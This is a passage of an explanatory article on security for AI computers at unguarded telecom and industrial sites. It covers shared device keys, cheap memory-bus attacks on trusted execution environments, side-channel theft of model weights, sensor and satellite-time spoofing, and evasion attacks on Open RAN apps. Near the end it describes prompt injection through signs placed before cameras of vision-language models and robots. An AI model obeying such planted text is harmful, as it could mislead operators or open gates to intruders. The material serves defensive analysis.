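Siemens acknowledged in a security bulletin that its S7-1200 and S7-1500 industrial controllers (PLCs) shared a built-in private key across the product families. A sophisticated attacker with one PLC could discover the key offline. They could then extract passwords from another PLC's configuration, if they had access to that configuration, or alter traffic between a PLC and the operator's screens.

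Siemens chose a fixed key in 2013 because it considered separate keys too much work for customers. Later versions protect each device's configuration with a separate password. To get this protection, customers must install the new firmware, update each PLC's configuration and load it onto the device. Siemens knew of no incidents involving the key. An attacker also still needed the configuration or a position on the network, so the shared key reduced the work of attacking further sites but did not eliminate it.

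Passwords can create the same problem, and shared credentials probably helped the attackers who hit Polish energy sites in December 2025. *Embedded Device Cryptography in the Field* (Kropivny, 2015) called shared secrets on widely deployed devices "massive central points of failure".

Makers of AI products have repeated the mistake. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) describes a commercial four-legged robot whose phone app has the same encryption key written into its code for every user. An attacker could use the key to decrypt the robot's wireless setup session, steal the home's Wi-Fi password and attack other devices there. The key could be obtained without opening a robot, so *V* was close to zero.

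Checks meant to catch altered devices can depend on a shared secret. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) examines attestation schemes that check a whole group of devices at once. One of them, SIMPLE+, gives every device the same two keys, so an attacker who physically compromises one device may endanger the group. The minimum defence the paper describes is to stop one compromised device from affecting the security of the rest.

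Published attacks on cars give some idea of how often hardware attacks reach beyond one unit. In six of the ten attacks that Breier and Hou examined, the attackers obtained a secret or firmware common to many units. In two others, the reach depended on whether vehicles shared keys. In one case, anyone holding the manufacturer's key could clone a remote control after eavesdropping on two messages. Because Breier and Hou selected the ten studies and all ten describe successful attacks, the six-in-ten figure can't be applied to car electronics in general, let alone to telecom cabinets.

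Even when each site has its own secrets, later sites can be easier to attack than the first. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) concerns an expensive laboratory method for reading keys from chips. According to the paper, the main motive for such an effort is a key shared by all devices, but chips of the same family also have the same layout, so an attacker can practise on one and then extract a different key from another. For one difficult attack, Breier and Hou's reference values are up to six months for the first attacker and up to a week for someone following the published method. Publication therefore sharply reduces *F* for later attackers, but with separate secrets they still incur *V* at every site, which keeps a physical attack from scaling.

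### A fleet and a central cloud

| | Central cloud | Fleet of unattended sites |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | A few buildings, plus the services exposed to the internet | Hundreds or thousands of doors and modems, plus the central controller |
| Guards | People on site day and night | A lock and perhaps an alarm |
| Value per location | High, because many customers' data and models are in one place | Low, unless the site holds a shared secret or a valuable model |
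| Largest single loss | A building, or a whole region if its buildings fail together | One site if failures are independent, the whole fleet if not |
| Speed of repair | Hours for many software faults, months for a wrecked building | One visit for one site, a long queue of visits if many need one |

The cloud's weak point is how large its worst loss can be. In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Amazon Web Services, a leading cloud company, describes an October 2025 failure that was not caused by an attack. The failure disrupted customers' applications in the northern Virginia region during three distinct periods over about fourteen and a half hours.

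In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Security guards can do little to stop such attacks. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage, cut power and led to water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). At the end of April, neither the UAE nor the Bahrain region could yet support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly six months.

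AWS divides each region into zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the standard plans for switching between zones failed. Both zones were exposed to the same war despite being in separate buildings.

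Three drones could not destroy 2,100 towers that way, which is the best argument for distribution. Where mobile coverage overlaps, neighbouring towers can pick up much of a lost tower's traffic. Elisa's controller can switch to another battery. The argument holds only if the remaining sites have spare capacity and can do the missing site's job, which is often not the case in industry. For example, if a village's only pumping station fails, stations elsewhere cannot supply its water.

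The sites must also be able to run without the central controller, at least for a while, and must not all share a secret, software flaw or power supply. If the comparable data centre has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of total loss, the example fleet's chance is lower only when *c* is below about 0.11 per cent. When *c* is 5 per cent, the fleet's chance of total loss is about 44 times the data centre's. A fleet with shared secrets can therefore have both more frequent small losses and a higher chance of total loss than a data centre.

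### What an operator would need to measure

The values of *p* and *c* used here are illustrative, and an operator should replace them with its own. To estimate *p*, the operator needs a count of confirmed intrusions, the number of sites and years the count covers, and an idea of how many intrusions the count misses. Theft statistics are a poor substitute for this count, and Wireless Estimator's *Communications infrastructure theft and vandalism are more severe than presented* argues that they are probably too low.

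The rate also changes over time and between places. The FCC counted 9,770 incidents of theft and vandalism in the first half of 2025, nearly double the previous six months, and warned that the pace was accelerating. USTelecom's total for the whole year implies about 8,600 in the second half, so the acceleration had stopped if the two counts are comparable. AT&T had more than 7,000 incidents in 2025, many at places hit more than once, according to PhoneArena's *AT&T counted more than 7,000 copper theft and vandalism accidents this year* (2025). If break-ins cluster in the same way, an operator should estimate *p* separately for different kinds of site. The expected number of intrusions is then the sum of the probabilities for each site, and the operator can spend first on the sites that contribute most to it.

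An operator that would have noticed any intrusions can use a clean record to put an upper limit on *p*. Three years without an intrusion at 2,100 sites amount to 6,300 site-years. Under the statistical rule of three, dividing 3 by that number gives a limit of about 0.05 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the operator detects only half of all intrusions, the limit doubles to about 0.1 per cent, the figure used above.

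The same method is almost useless for *c*. In the worked example, the operator has a 64 per cent chance of going ten years without a fleet-wide loss, so ten years without one is weak evidence that the fleet is safe. Other companies' records help little because, as Böhme and colleagues point out, threats and defences change too fast for old data to stay relevant. They also found no study that had measured how far one party's security depends on another's in a real network.

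An operator can learn more about *c* by examining its own equipment. Breier and Hou recommend a *key inventory*, which lists every secret, where each device stores and uses it, and whether other devices share it. The inventory costs little compared with specialist laboratory work. For a fleet, it should also cover maintenance passwords and the accounts that sites use to reach the central controller. The operator can then send a device from a working site to a testing laboratory and check whether anything the laboratory extracts also works at a second site.

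## What someone holding the hardware can extract or change

What a laboratory or a skilled thief can extract from a stolen computer depends on which protections the operator has switched on and which attackers they were designed to stop. Many designers had in mind a hacker on the network rather than someone who could physically tamper with the hardware.

In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, United States, 2026), Oesch, Weber and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker who hold the device. The first can read its storage, use its debug ports and measure its power draw. The second also has a laboratory for opening chips and probing the circuits inside. In their view, calling a device secure means little without specifying the attacker's resources, including time, equipment and the number of captured devices.

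### What the computer holds

The table lists what a thief may find in an AI computer at a tower or cabinet and shows whether the operator can limit the damage afterwards.

| Contents | Use to a thief | Can the operator cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learned in training | A free copy of the model, which also helps in designing inputs that fool it | No |
| Network keys and passwords | Posing as the site | Yes, once the operator notices the theft |
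| SIM card | Joining the operator's mobile data network from another modem | Yes, once the operator notices the theft |
| Logs and settings | Learning the central controller's address, account names and maintenance routines | Only by changing the addresses and accounts |
| Stored data, such as camera footage | Blackmail, or selling personal data | No |

A SIM card uses a secret key to answer the mobile network's authentication challenges, and the key never leaves the card. A thief seldom needs to extract the key, because moving the card to another modem is much easier. Many operators connect their sites through a *private APN*, a closed mobile-data network for one organisation's SIM-equipped devices, and a stolen card may give access to it.

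Oesch and colleagues cite Verkada, a security-camera company whose cameras ran AI on the device. In 2021, hackers exploited poor password and network controls to get into 150,000 live customer cameras and obtain audio recordings, physical addresses and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. That attack was remote, but someone who dismantles a single camera may find the Wi-Fi password for its site inside.

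### Secure boot, disk encryption and key chips

Secure boot, in its strict form, checks the digital signature on each piece of software before the computer runs it. The first check is made by code fixed in the processor, called the *root of trust* because every later check depends on it being correct. If the checks work, the computer will not run a doctored operating system, even if an intruder installs one and puts the computer back. However, secure boot does not encrypt the drive, and it cannot detect a hidden flaw in software that the operator has approved.

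The usual physical attack on a processor's security checks is *fault injection*, in which a brief disturbance to the power supply makes the processor skip a check or get it wrong. Some chips also have design mistakes that no update can repair. Oesch and colleagues cite the example of Starbleed, a 2020 attack on two families of Xilinx FPGAs. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure, and radio equipment often contains them. Starbleed required access only to the chip's configuration interface, and it defeated both the encryption that kept the circuit design secret and the check that the design was genuine.

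*Disk encryption* makes a drive unreadable to someone who removes it from the computer. Nobody is at a tower to type a password after a power cut, so the site computer has to unlock its own drive. A thief who takes the whole machine also takes the means of unlocking the drive, and the key is in the machine's memory once it is running.

The operator could instead have the central controller send the key over the network each time the computer starts. A stolen computer could not unlock its drive once the operator had cancelled that computer's access. But the site could not restart while its network link was down, and a storm that cuts the power may well cut the link too.

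A *key chip*, usually a trusted platform module (TPM), stores the disk key separately and releases it only if the computer has started with the expected software, so a thief can't get the key by starting the machine from a different operating system. If the chip is a separate component and its connection to the processor is unencrypted, an attacker can read the key by probing the wires when the chip releases it. Some processors have a built-in key store, which removes those wires, so an attacker has to use fault injection or much more expensive laboratory methods for reading keys from silicon.

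### Protecting data while the computer uses it

Disk encryption cannot protect a model's weights while the model is running, because the computer must decrypt them to run it. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's own operating system. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. Nvidia offers similar protection for GPUs, called Confidential Computing.

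The processor encrypts whatever a trusted execution environment (TEE) writes to the memory chips. It also signs the attestation evidence with a key that the manufacturer certifies. A model's owner can withhold the model's decryption key until this evidence arrives, as in Microsoft's design.

The trusted execution environments (TEEs) on smaller processors usually have little protected memory, so designers put only some of a model's layers inside and leave the others exposed. If the private model derives from a public one, an attacker may be able to reconstruct much of the protected layers. Some attacks on TEEs need no extra hardware. Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, which broke Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX by misusing the processor's own power controls to cause faults.

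Server processors keep most of their data in separate memory modules that plug into the motherboard. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access could monitor the connection between the processor and these modules. The data was encrypted but the memory addresses were not, and the pattern of addresses revealed secrets. Such equipment reportedly cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on trusted execution environments (TEEs) often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory exercises.

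### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

That argument became much weaker in the autumn of 2025, when researchers published three cheap attacks within about a month. All three use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe the most widely applicable of the three. They built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. It works on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory.

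The attack exploits *deterministic encryption*, which means that Intel's and AMD's server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An observer cannot decode the encrypted data directly but can recognise when it repeats.

Researchers recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation by spotting repeated encrypted values. When the processor signs something, it fills a table with values and then looks some of them up, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each table entry, matched the later look-ups against those records, and worked out the key from the order of the matches.

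Stronger encryption would add a different value each time it encrypted data, so identical data would not produce identical ciphertext. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers used this method but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel gave up the method in the server version to support up to a terabyte.

The interposer could watch only one memory channel, but Intel enables these protections only when at least eight memory modules are installed. The researchers therefore also had to modify the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, to steer the data they wanted to the module they were watching. This would be hard for a passer-by at a cabinet, since secure boot should reject a modified kernel, but someone who buys the same type of server can install their own system. The attack still counts as a failure of the TEE, which is supposed to withstand a hostile operating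 system.

The stolen key came from a machine with Intel's highest trust rating. The researchers could use it to sign false evidence for any computer, including one not running a trusted execution environment (TEE). They then presented an Nvidia GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Because the processor's evidence was forged, nothing reliable tied the GPU's evidence to the machine that presented it. They ran GPU jobs without TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's check. At a tower, an intruder could use the same method to run an altered model while the central controller's records listed the approved one.

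AMD's newest server chips have a feature that hides encrypted data from other software on the machine, but not from a device on the memory connection. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on these chips too.

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an earlier attack by researchers at the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue. WireTap also only observes the signals, and it extracts an SGX attestation key. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven announced with the University of Birmingham, interferes with the signals so that the processor reads or writes the wrong part of memory. An attacker can use it to change protected data as well as read it, and according to KU Leuven, the attack leaves no trace.

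| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of device | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Listens | Alters memory accesses | Listens |
| Protections affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer whose company builds on TEEs, estimates that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. A news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. The difference between the TEE.fail estimates hardly matters at a site 40 minutes from the nearest technician, because the attacker could finish before the technician arrived in either case.

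### "Out of scope" at a site without guards

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying, as it had in 2021, that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks. Against a physical attacker, the encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection from altered or replayed data. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the public reference number for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the later attack, takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no mitigations.

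Intel suggests an integrity mode on its two latest generations of server chips as a partial remedy for Battering RAM. But integrity checks detect changes to memory, so they miss a device that only reads data travelling to and from it. Intel's notice lists both generations among those affected by TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update to the processor's internal code can change how these chips encrypt memory, so an operator who buys one today will have the weakness for as long as the server lasts.

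Schneier, a well-known security writer, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Many customers bought TEEs so that they would not have to trust whoever runs the machine. But the chipmakers' technical documents did state that physical attacks were out of scope, and that limit is reasonable in a well-guarded data centre. The engineer's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites, but concedes that only these measures prevent someone with a $1,000 kit from extracting the attestation keys.

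Only a lock and perhaps an alarm protect a street cabinet. The chipmakers' reply is honest, but it means the cabinet's owner cannot rely on a TEE against anyone who can open the door. A TEE still helps against a remote hacker who takes over the operating system or another company's software on a shared server. The small industrial computers that control batteries and pumps seldom have server-grade TEEs, so the three attacks matter mainly where an operator has installed an AI-RAN server or rents out computing capacity.

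Attacks that forge attestation evidence matter most for valuable models. If a model's owner sends the decryption key to any computer that presents valid evidence, an attacker who forges that evidence receives the key and can decrypt the whole model, however large it is.

An operator can make this harder by accepting evidence only from processors on its own list, a defence that Chuang and colleagues recommend. A key extracted from a second-hand server would then be useless, and the attacker would have to attack one of the operator's own machines. A telecom company knows which processors it has bought, so it can keep such a list more easily than several of the researchers' targets, which were blockchain networks that anyone can join.

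Intel has published a standard way for owners to sign for their processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, but the tools had not shipped when the engineer wrote the essay. Resetting a processor gives it a new identity and invalidates the old endorsement, which would help an operator recover after a break-in. Because the endorsement identifies only the processor's owner, and not who has opened the cabinet, the operator should cancel a server's identity after any unexplained visit, even if the server passes attestation.

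### Recovering a model from its electrical signals

An attacker who cannot copy a model's files or forge an attestation may still be able to learn something from the chip's power use or the faint radio signals it gives off. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results to a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input

Each update flips some bits in the chip, and the flips affect the signal. An attacker who knows the input can calculate how many bits each possible weight would flip, then find the weight whose predicted flips best match many recordings of the signal. This method, *correlation power analysis*, was developed to steal encryption keys.

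*BarraCUDA* (2023) attacked a model running on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small GPU computer for robots and cameras, by measuring the radio signals the device gives off. The researchers placed a probe next to the GPU and fed the model inputs of their choice. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of the field, they made around 15 million recordings over ten days and recovered weights from the model's convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images.

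In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made the attack much more efficient. They targeted the newer Jetson Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the computation in modern AI. A GPU multiplies the same weight by many inputs at once, and the researchers modelled the combined signal instead of trying to isolate one calculation. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network, needing 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average. At the pace of the Jetson Nano attack, about 17 recordings a second, collecting that many would take roughly one and a half to five hours.

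Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover individual weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, from a signal picked up at a distance. They placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, with a pane of glass in between. They assumed they already knew the seven neighbouring weights, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After two million recordings, the right answer ranked first in one case and within the top dozen in two others. They do not consider this practical yet. They add that metal shielding would prevent the attack at a distance, and a closed steel cabinet should already provide some.

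An attack on Google's Edge TPU, a low-power AI chip, has reconstructed a model's layer settings with 99.91 per cent accuracy. These settings describe the model's architecture, according to NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*. Knowing them saves a thief design work, but the thief still has to get the weights or train new ones.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) report in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that no published attack of this kind has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. To find out why, they simulated an attacker who could read the leaked signal without any noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to extract a key from AES, the standard encryption method. Making a working copy of a simple eight-layer image network took 5,000 recordings, and the 11-layer VGG-11 took 20,000. Even 200,000 were not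 enough for ResNet-18, a common image model that they count as 21 layers.

One reason is that a network discards information as it works. Photographs of a thousand different dogs all end up as "dog", so the values in the deeper layers vary less, and the attacker has less to compare. Rounding also hides differences between weights. In the 16-bit number format that many models use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. Adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 therefore leaves it at 8, and an attacker can't distinguish the two weights that produced those amounts from any recording of that step.

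Even a little noise could make the attack take a hundred times as much work, and with realistic noise the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings. The Kraken result is much better but not directly comparable, because Horvath and colleagues attacked simple 8-bit whole-number weights and set most of the inputs to zero.

In the simulations, the number of recordings needed depended little on the number of weights but grew exponentially with the number of layers. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model by the standards of late 2026, has 16 blocks with several layers each. Extracting a complete modern language model through its signals is therefore well beyond what researchers have shown.

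A thief may have a shortcut if a company has adapted an open model with *LoRA*, a method that trains a relatively small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The thief can download the open model and needs to extract only the extra weights. Horvath and colleagues calculate that finding each extra weight could mean searching up to about 18 trillion combinations (44 bits). They consider that feasible for someone with enough computing power, but they have not extracted a complete set.

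The data a model processes can leak more easily than its weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a probe against the underside of the board. After training on 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV", their system correctly identified 97.2 per cent of the time which of them the model was writing. For words outside that training set, the correct word was among its top 100 candidates, out of about 128,000, in 67 per cent of cases. The system could also recover the gist of users' prompts.

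The researchers fixed the processor's speed and controlled the wording of the prompts, so a real attacker would probably be less successful. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues aim to recover inputs from the Edge TPU in a similar way. An intruder at a traffic cabinet would find it easier to film the junction than to recover images of it from the processor. The risk is greater where an operator rents computing capacity to a hospital or a bank and a dishonest technician can hide a probe inside the case.

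### Keys, costs and disguised weights

Oesch and colleagues would give each device its own keys and would not let any site hold a key that can approve software for the fleet. They also discuss giving each site a slightly different model, so that an attack designed on a stolen copy might fail elsewhere. It is unclear whether this would work, because inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same job. The operator would also have to test and update every variant.

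Attestation evidence covers only the moment of the check, so it does not prove that the computer used the approved model an hour later. Cancelling a site's permission stops future deliveries but cannot recall weights that a thief has already copied. A hidden *watermark* in each site's copy can help the owner prove the theft or trace the leak, but it does not stop the thief from using the model privately.

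Circuit designers can use *masking* to make signals harder to read by splitting each value into random parts that mean nothing separately. In designs that Oesch and colleagues cite, this multiplied a combined measure of chip area and computing time by 4.7 to 5.4. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found masking too demanding for microcontrollers but secure boot workable. *Shuffling*, which randomises the order of the calculations, adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the order from the signals.

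Another idea is to change the weights regularly without changing the model's answers. Take two neighbouring layers, where *x* is the input, *h* the result of the first layer and *z* the result of the second:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), z = Vh + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The device can then use these weights instead:

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

*P* puts the first layer's neurons in a different order, and *D* multiplies each by a positive number. The second layer reverses both changes, so *z* stays the same. For example, if one neuron's output doubles, the second layer halves the weight it applies to that output. Changing *P* and *D* at every restart prevents an attacker from combining recordings made before and after a restart.

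The chipmaker NXP described the method in a 2024 patent application. The scaling does not work with some alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU. An attacker can still make many recordings between restarts, and the method does not protect against someone who copies the model's files and runs them.

### Tamper sensors and false alarms

A tamper sensor detects an opened case or an abnormal voltage or temperature, and can erase the computer's keys before an intruder reaches them. Some FPGAs have voltage and temperature sensors and automatic key erasure built in. A sensor that guards the whole case needs its own battery, because an intruder could otherwise cut the power first, and someone has to replace that battery at every site.

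False alarms are likely to be the larger cost. The example fleet has 2,100 sites and about two intrusions a year. If each site's sensor detected every intrusion but gave a false alarm once in 20 years, the operator would get about 105 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 50 would be genuine. If each erased computer needed a visit, technicians would make about two unnecessary trips a week.

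False alarms may also come in clusters. A heatwave could push hundreds of cabinets past the same temperature limit in one afternoon, and a defence against single break-ins would disable much of the fleet. An attacker could also cause an outage without breaking in, because, as Oesch and colleagues warn, someone who can trigger the alarm on purpose can shut a device down at a critical moment.

If the tamper sensor erases only the keys for the AI model and for the site's access to the central controller, the radios and batteries can keep running on fixed settings. The operator can also require two signs of tampering, such as an open case and a moved computer, before anything is erased. This reduces false alarms but gives a careful intruder a better chance of avoiding detection. Requiring two signs is probably still better for most cabinets, because losing one site's keys to an intruder should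 do less harm than a hundred outages a year.

### Keeping the weights somewhere else

The surest protection is still to keep the model in a guarded building, as Elisa does, which requires no extra sensors or special chips. If a site needs decisions faster than a distant model can deliver them, operators can compromise by installing a small, replaceable model there and keeping the expensive one in the data centre for harder decisions.

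An operator should first ask how much the model is worth to anyone else. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers. About half of the papers on defences deal with intellectual property theft, compared with a quarter of the papers on attacks. For a model as ordinary as the car counter, the operator's money is better spent on protecting the keys than the model.

Even if the operator moves a model off site, an intruder who takes over a site's identity can send the central model thousands of questions and train an imitation on the answers. The operator can slow this down by limiting each site to the number and type of requests it normally needs.

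## Misleading the AI through sensors and local data

An AI system can make the wrong decision even when every lock, key chip and encrypted drive at its site works as intended, because it acts on measurements of the world outside the computer. Temperature sensors, satellite antennas and traffic cameras have to be exposed to work, and strangers can often get close to them. The least privileged attacker that Oesch and colleagues consider can only choose what a device's sensors pick up and watch how the device responds. Keeping the model's weights secret does not stop this attacker, because the model can still misclassify a doctored image.

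An attacker can falsify a measurement at the sensor or on its way to the model, send false timing signals, or place something in front of a camera. If the operator retrains the model on data from the sites, false data can also affect decisions long after the attacker has left.

### Interfering with a sensor

Solar inverters convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid, using voltage and current sensors inside the case. In *ReThink*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2024) falsified those sensors' readings by aiming radio signals at the inverters from outside.

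The wiring on a sensor's circuit board picks up the signal like a small aerial. The sensor's amplifier turns part of it into a steady voltage, which adds to the real measurement. Because the amplifier's two input wires differ slightly in layout, the signal's frequency determines whether the reading rises or falls. The inverters complied with interference standards, but those standards cover accidental interference, mostly at frequencies below 1 GHz.

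On a development kit, the researchers lowered the reading for an internal voltage that should stay at about 385 volts. The controller compensated by raising the real voltage, which passed 500 volts within seconds and burned out a capacitor. The researchers also shut down all five commercial models they tested, but did not try to destroy them. They made ten attempts on each from different angles, and their most reliable method worked every time with 10 to 20 watts of transmitting power.

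The attacker needs no password and no contact with the equipment, but must know which inverter the site uses in order to buy one and find the right frequencies in advance. A portable version of the attack equipment cost $157 and fitted in a shoulder bag.

The main limit is range, which was about a metre and a half at 20 watts. One of the five models, made by Huawei, was vulnerable only with its case removed. That case was twice as thick as the others the researchers cut open, and it had no LCD screen to let the signal in.

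With the local grid company's cooperation, the team also attacked a small working grid that serves a mountain village. They shut down all five of its solar inverters for about a minute. The grid's frequency fell by 1.5 Hz, and a 150-kilowatt-hour battery took over the supply. In a simulation where the battery ran out, the village lost power.

These inverters used conventional control programs, but the attack should also work on an AI model that receives the same false voltages and has no other measurement to compare them with. Yang and colleagues expect some battery inverters to have the same weakness because their circuits are similar. They did not test telecom rectifiers, and a closed steel cabinet would probably weaken the signal.

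### Altering a reading on its way to the model

Open RAN is a set of standards that lets mobile operators combine radio equipment and control software from different vendors. Its controllers run third-party apps, many built around AI models, that read network measurements from a shared database. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) tests what a malicious app could do with permission to write to that database. The attacker could see the targeted app's inputs and decisions but not its model.

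The researchers first trained an imitation of the victim's model on the inputs and decisions they had observed. They then used the imitation to calculate one set of changes, *u*, that would alter the decision for most inputs:

C(x + u) ≠ C(x) for most x, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is a set of measurements, *C* is the model's decision and ε limits the size of the changes. The changes had to be reusable because the fastest apps act within a second, and calculating new changes for each input took 1.4 to 4 seconds with the larger imitation models.

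One target was an app that detects radio jamming, which the researchers ran on a test network with real radios. When ε, which sets the size of the changes to the app's input, was 0.5, the app's accuracy fell to 37 per cent, worse than guessing. The network then used an unsuitable transmission setting during jamming, which caused more errors and lower data rates. When ε was 0.1, accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent, so the attack needed fairly large changes to work.

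The other target was a power-saving app that switches extra cells on and off as demand changes. The researchers trained its model on 40 days of data from a real city's network and measured the effect on service in an emulator. With ε at 0.5, the attackers got the decision they wanted in 69 per cent of attempts and any wrong decision in 90 per cent. Switching off two of six extra cells at a busy time overloaded the cell that had to take on the users.

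This attacker already has software on the central controller. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes an attack that starts at a cell instead, in which one untrusted cell misleads a shared AI app that steers traffic between cells. An intruder who takes over a single tower's gateway is in a similar position. They can falsify only that tower's readings, but the model that receives those readings may also make decisions for neighbouring towers.

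### Interfering with satellite time

Neighbouring 5G base stations often share a frequency, so they all transmit at the same time and then all listen. Their timing has to be accurate to within 1.5 microseconds, or one base station will transmit while the next is listening. Many networks get the time from a satellite system such as GPS or Galileo. A receiver sets a master clock, which passes the time to the base stations over the network.

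Satellite signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (*jamming*) or imitate them (*spoofing*). Disruption to satellite navigation surged in Poland in the summer of 2026, according to China Daily's *Positioning service fails in Poland as GPS jams* (2026).

Turk Telekom and the test-equipment maker Calnex measured the effect on mobile networks in Ankara during the NATO summit of July 2026. *Telecom relying just on GNSS disrupted* (2026), published by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to satellite timing, summarises their findings. A base station that lost the satellite signal had nothing to check the network's timing against. It kept transmitting at the wrong moments, which could degrade or block service on other operators' networks as well.

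An attacker can also target the network link that carries the time to the radios. *TIMESAFE* (Groen, Di Valerio and colleagues, 2024) reports such an attack on a production-ready private 5G base station. Each clock on such a network announces how accurate it is, and the others follow the most accurate one. The researchers used a device already connected to the site's internal network to announce itself falsely as the best clock. The base station failed within two seconds, and staff had to intervene to restore it fully. The attack took little skill because this kind of equipment rarely authenticates the announcements.

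The network switch's settings greatly affect how quickly false messages cause disruption, as tests in *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) show. When the switch limited where the messages could go, the data rate halved after more than six minutes, and the base station crashed after nearly nine minutes. When the messages reached every machine, the radio unit crashed in about two seconds.

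An attacker who spoofs satellite signals can shift a receiver's time so gradually that it never loses the signal, so an operator may not notice the attack as they would a crash. Sharma, Owens and Kiernan (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks*, calculate that a drift of half a nanosecond per second would use up the whole 1.5-microsecond timing allowance in 50 minutes.

Galileo now signs its navigation messages so that receivers can reject forgeries. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that got past this check on two commercial receivers in a controlled setting. The attacks manipulated the receiver's clock along with the signal, so that old messages with valid signatures appeared current.

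All of these attacks affect the radio network whether or not it uses AI. In an AI-RAN, the model would also receive signals distorted by interference from the neighboring tower, and readings with wrong timestamps could lead it to misjudge the order of events.

### Text and patterns in front of a camera

The car-counting model in the street cabinet outputs only a number. It cannot understand a sign telling it to count zero cars, although a printed pattern might disrupt its count and a bag over the lens certainly would. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and replies in words, can also be attacked through written instructions, because it cannot reliably tell the operator's text from text in the picture. This attack is called *prompt injection*. *Threat modeling physical AI* (2026), published by Exein, which sells security software for such devices, points out that a sign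 held up to a camera can deliver an instruction without any network traffic for a firewall to block.

The closest experiments involve robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers an attacker who leaves hostile text where a robot will see it, such as a notice on a counter or a label on an appliance. The researchers added the text directly to the list of things the robot had observed, without using a camera, so mistakes in reading the sign could not affect the language model's response. They treat their success rates as an upper limit because a real camera would misread some of the text.

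*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) assumes the attacker cannot send the robot any prompt and knows nothing about its model. The attacker's difficulty is that long prompts that work when typed into a chatbot may not fit on a wall.

At an unattended site, the risk depends on what the model is allowed to do. If a vision-language model at a substation only describes what the camera sees, an attacker's sign produces a misleading report. The same sign might let someone in if the model can also open the gate for maintenance vehicles. Elisa's battery software uses market prices and equipment data rather than camera images, so a sign can't mislead it.

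### Poisoning a model that learns from its sites

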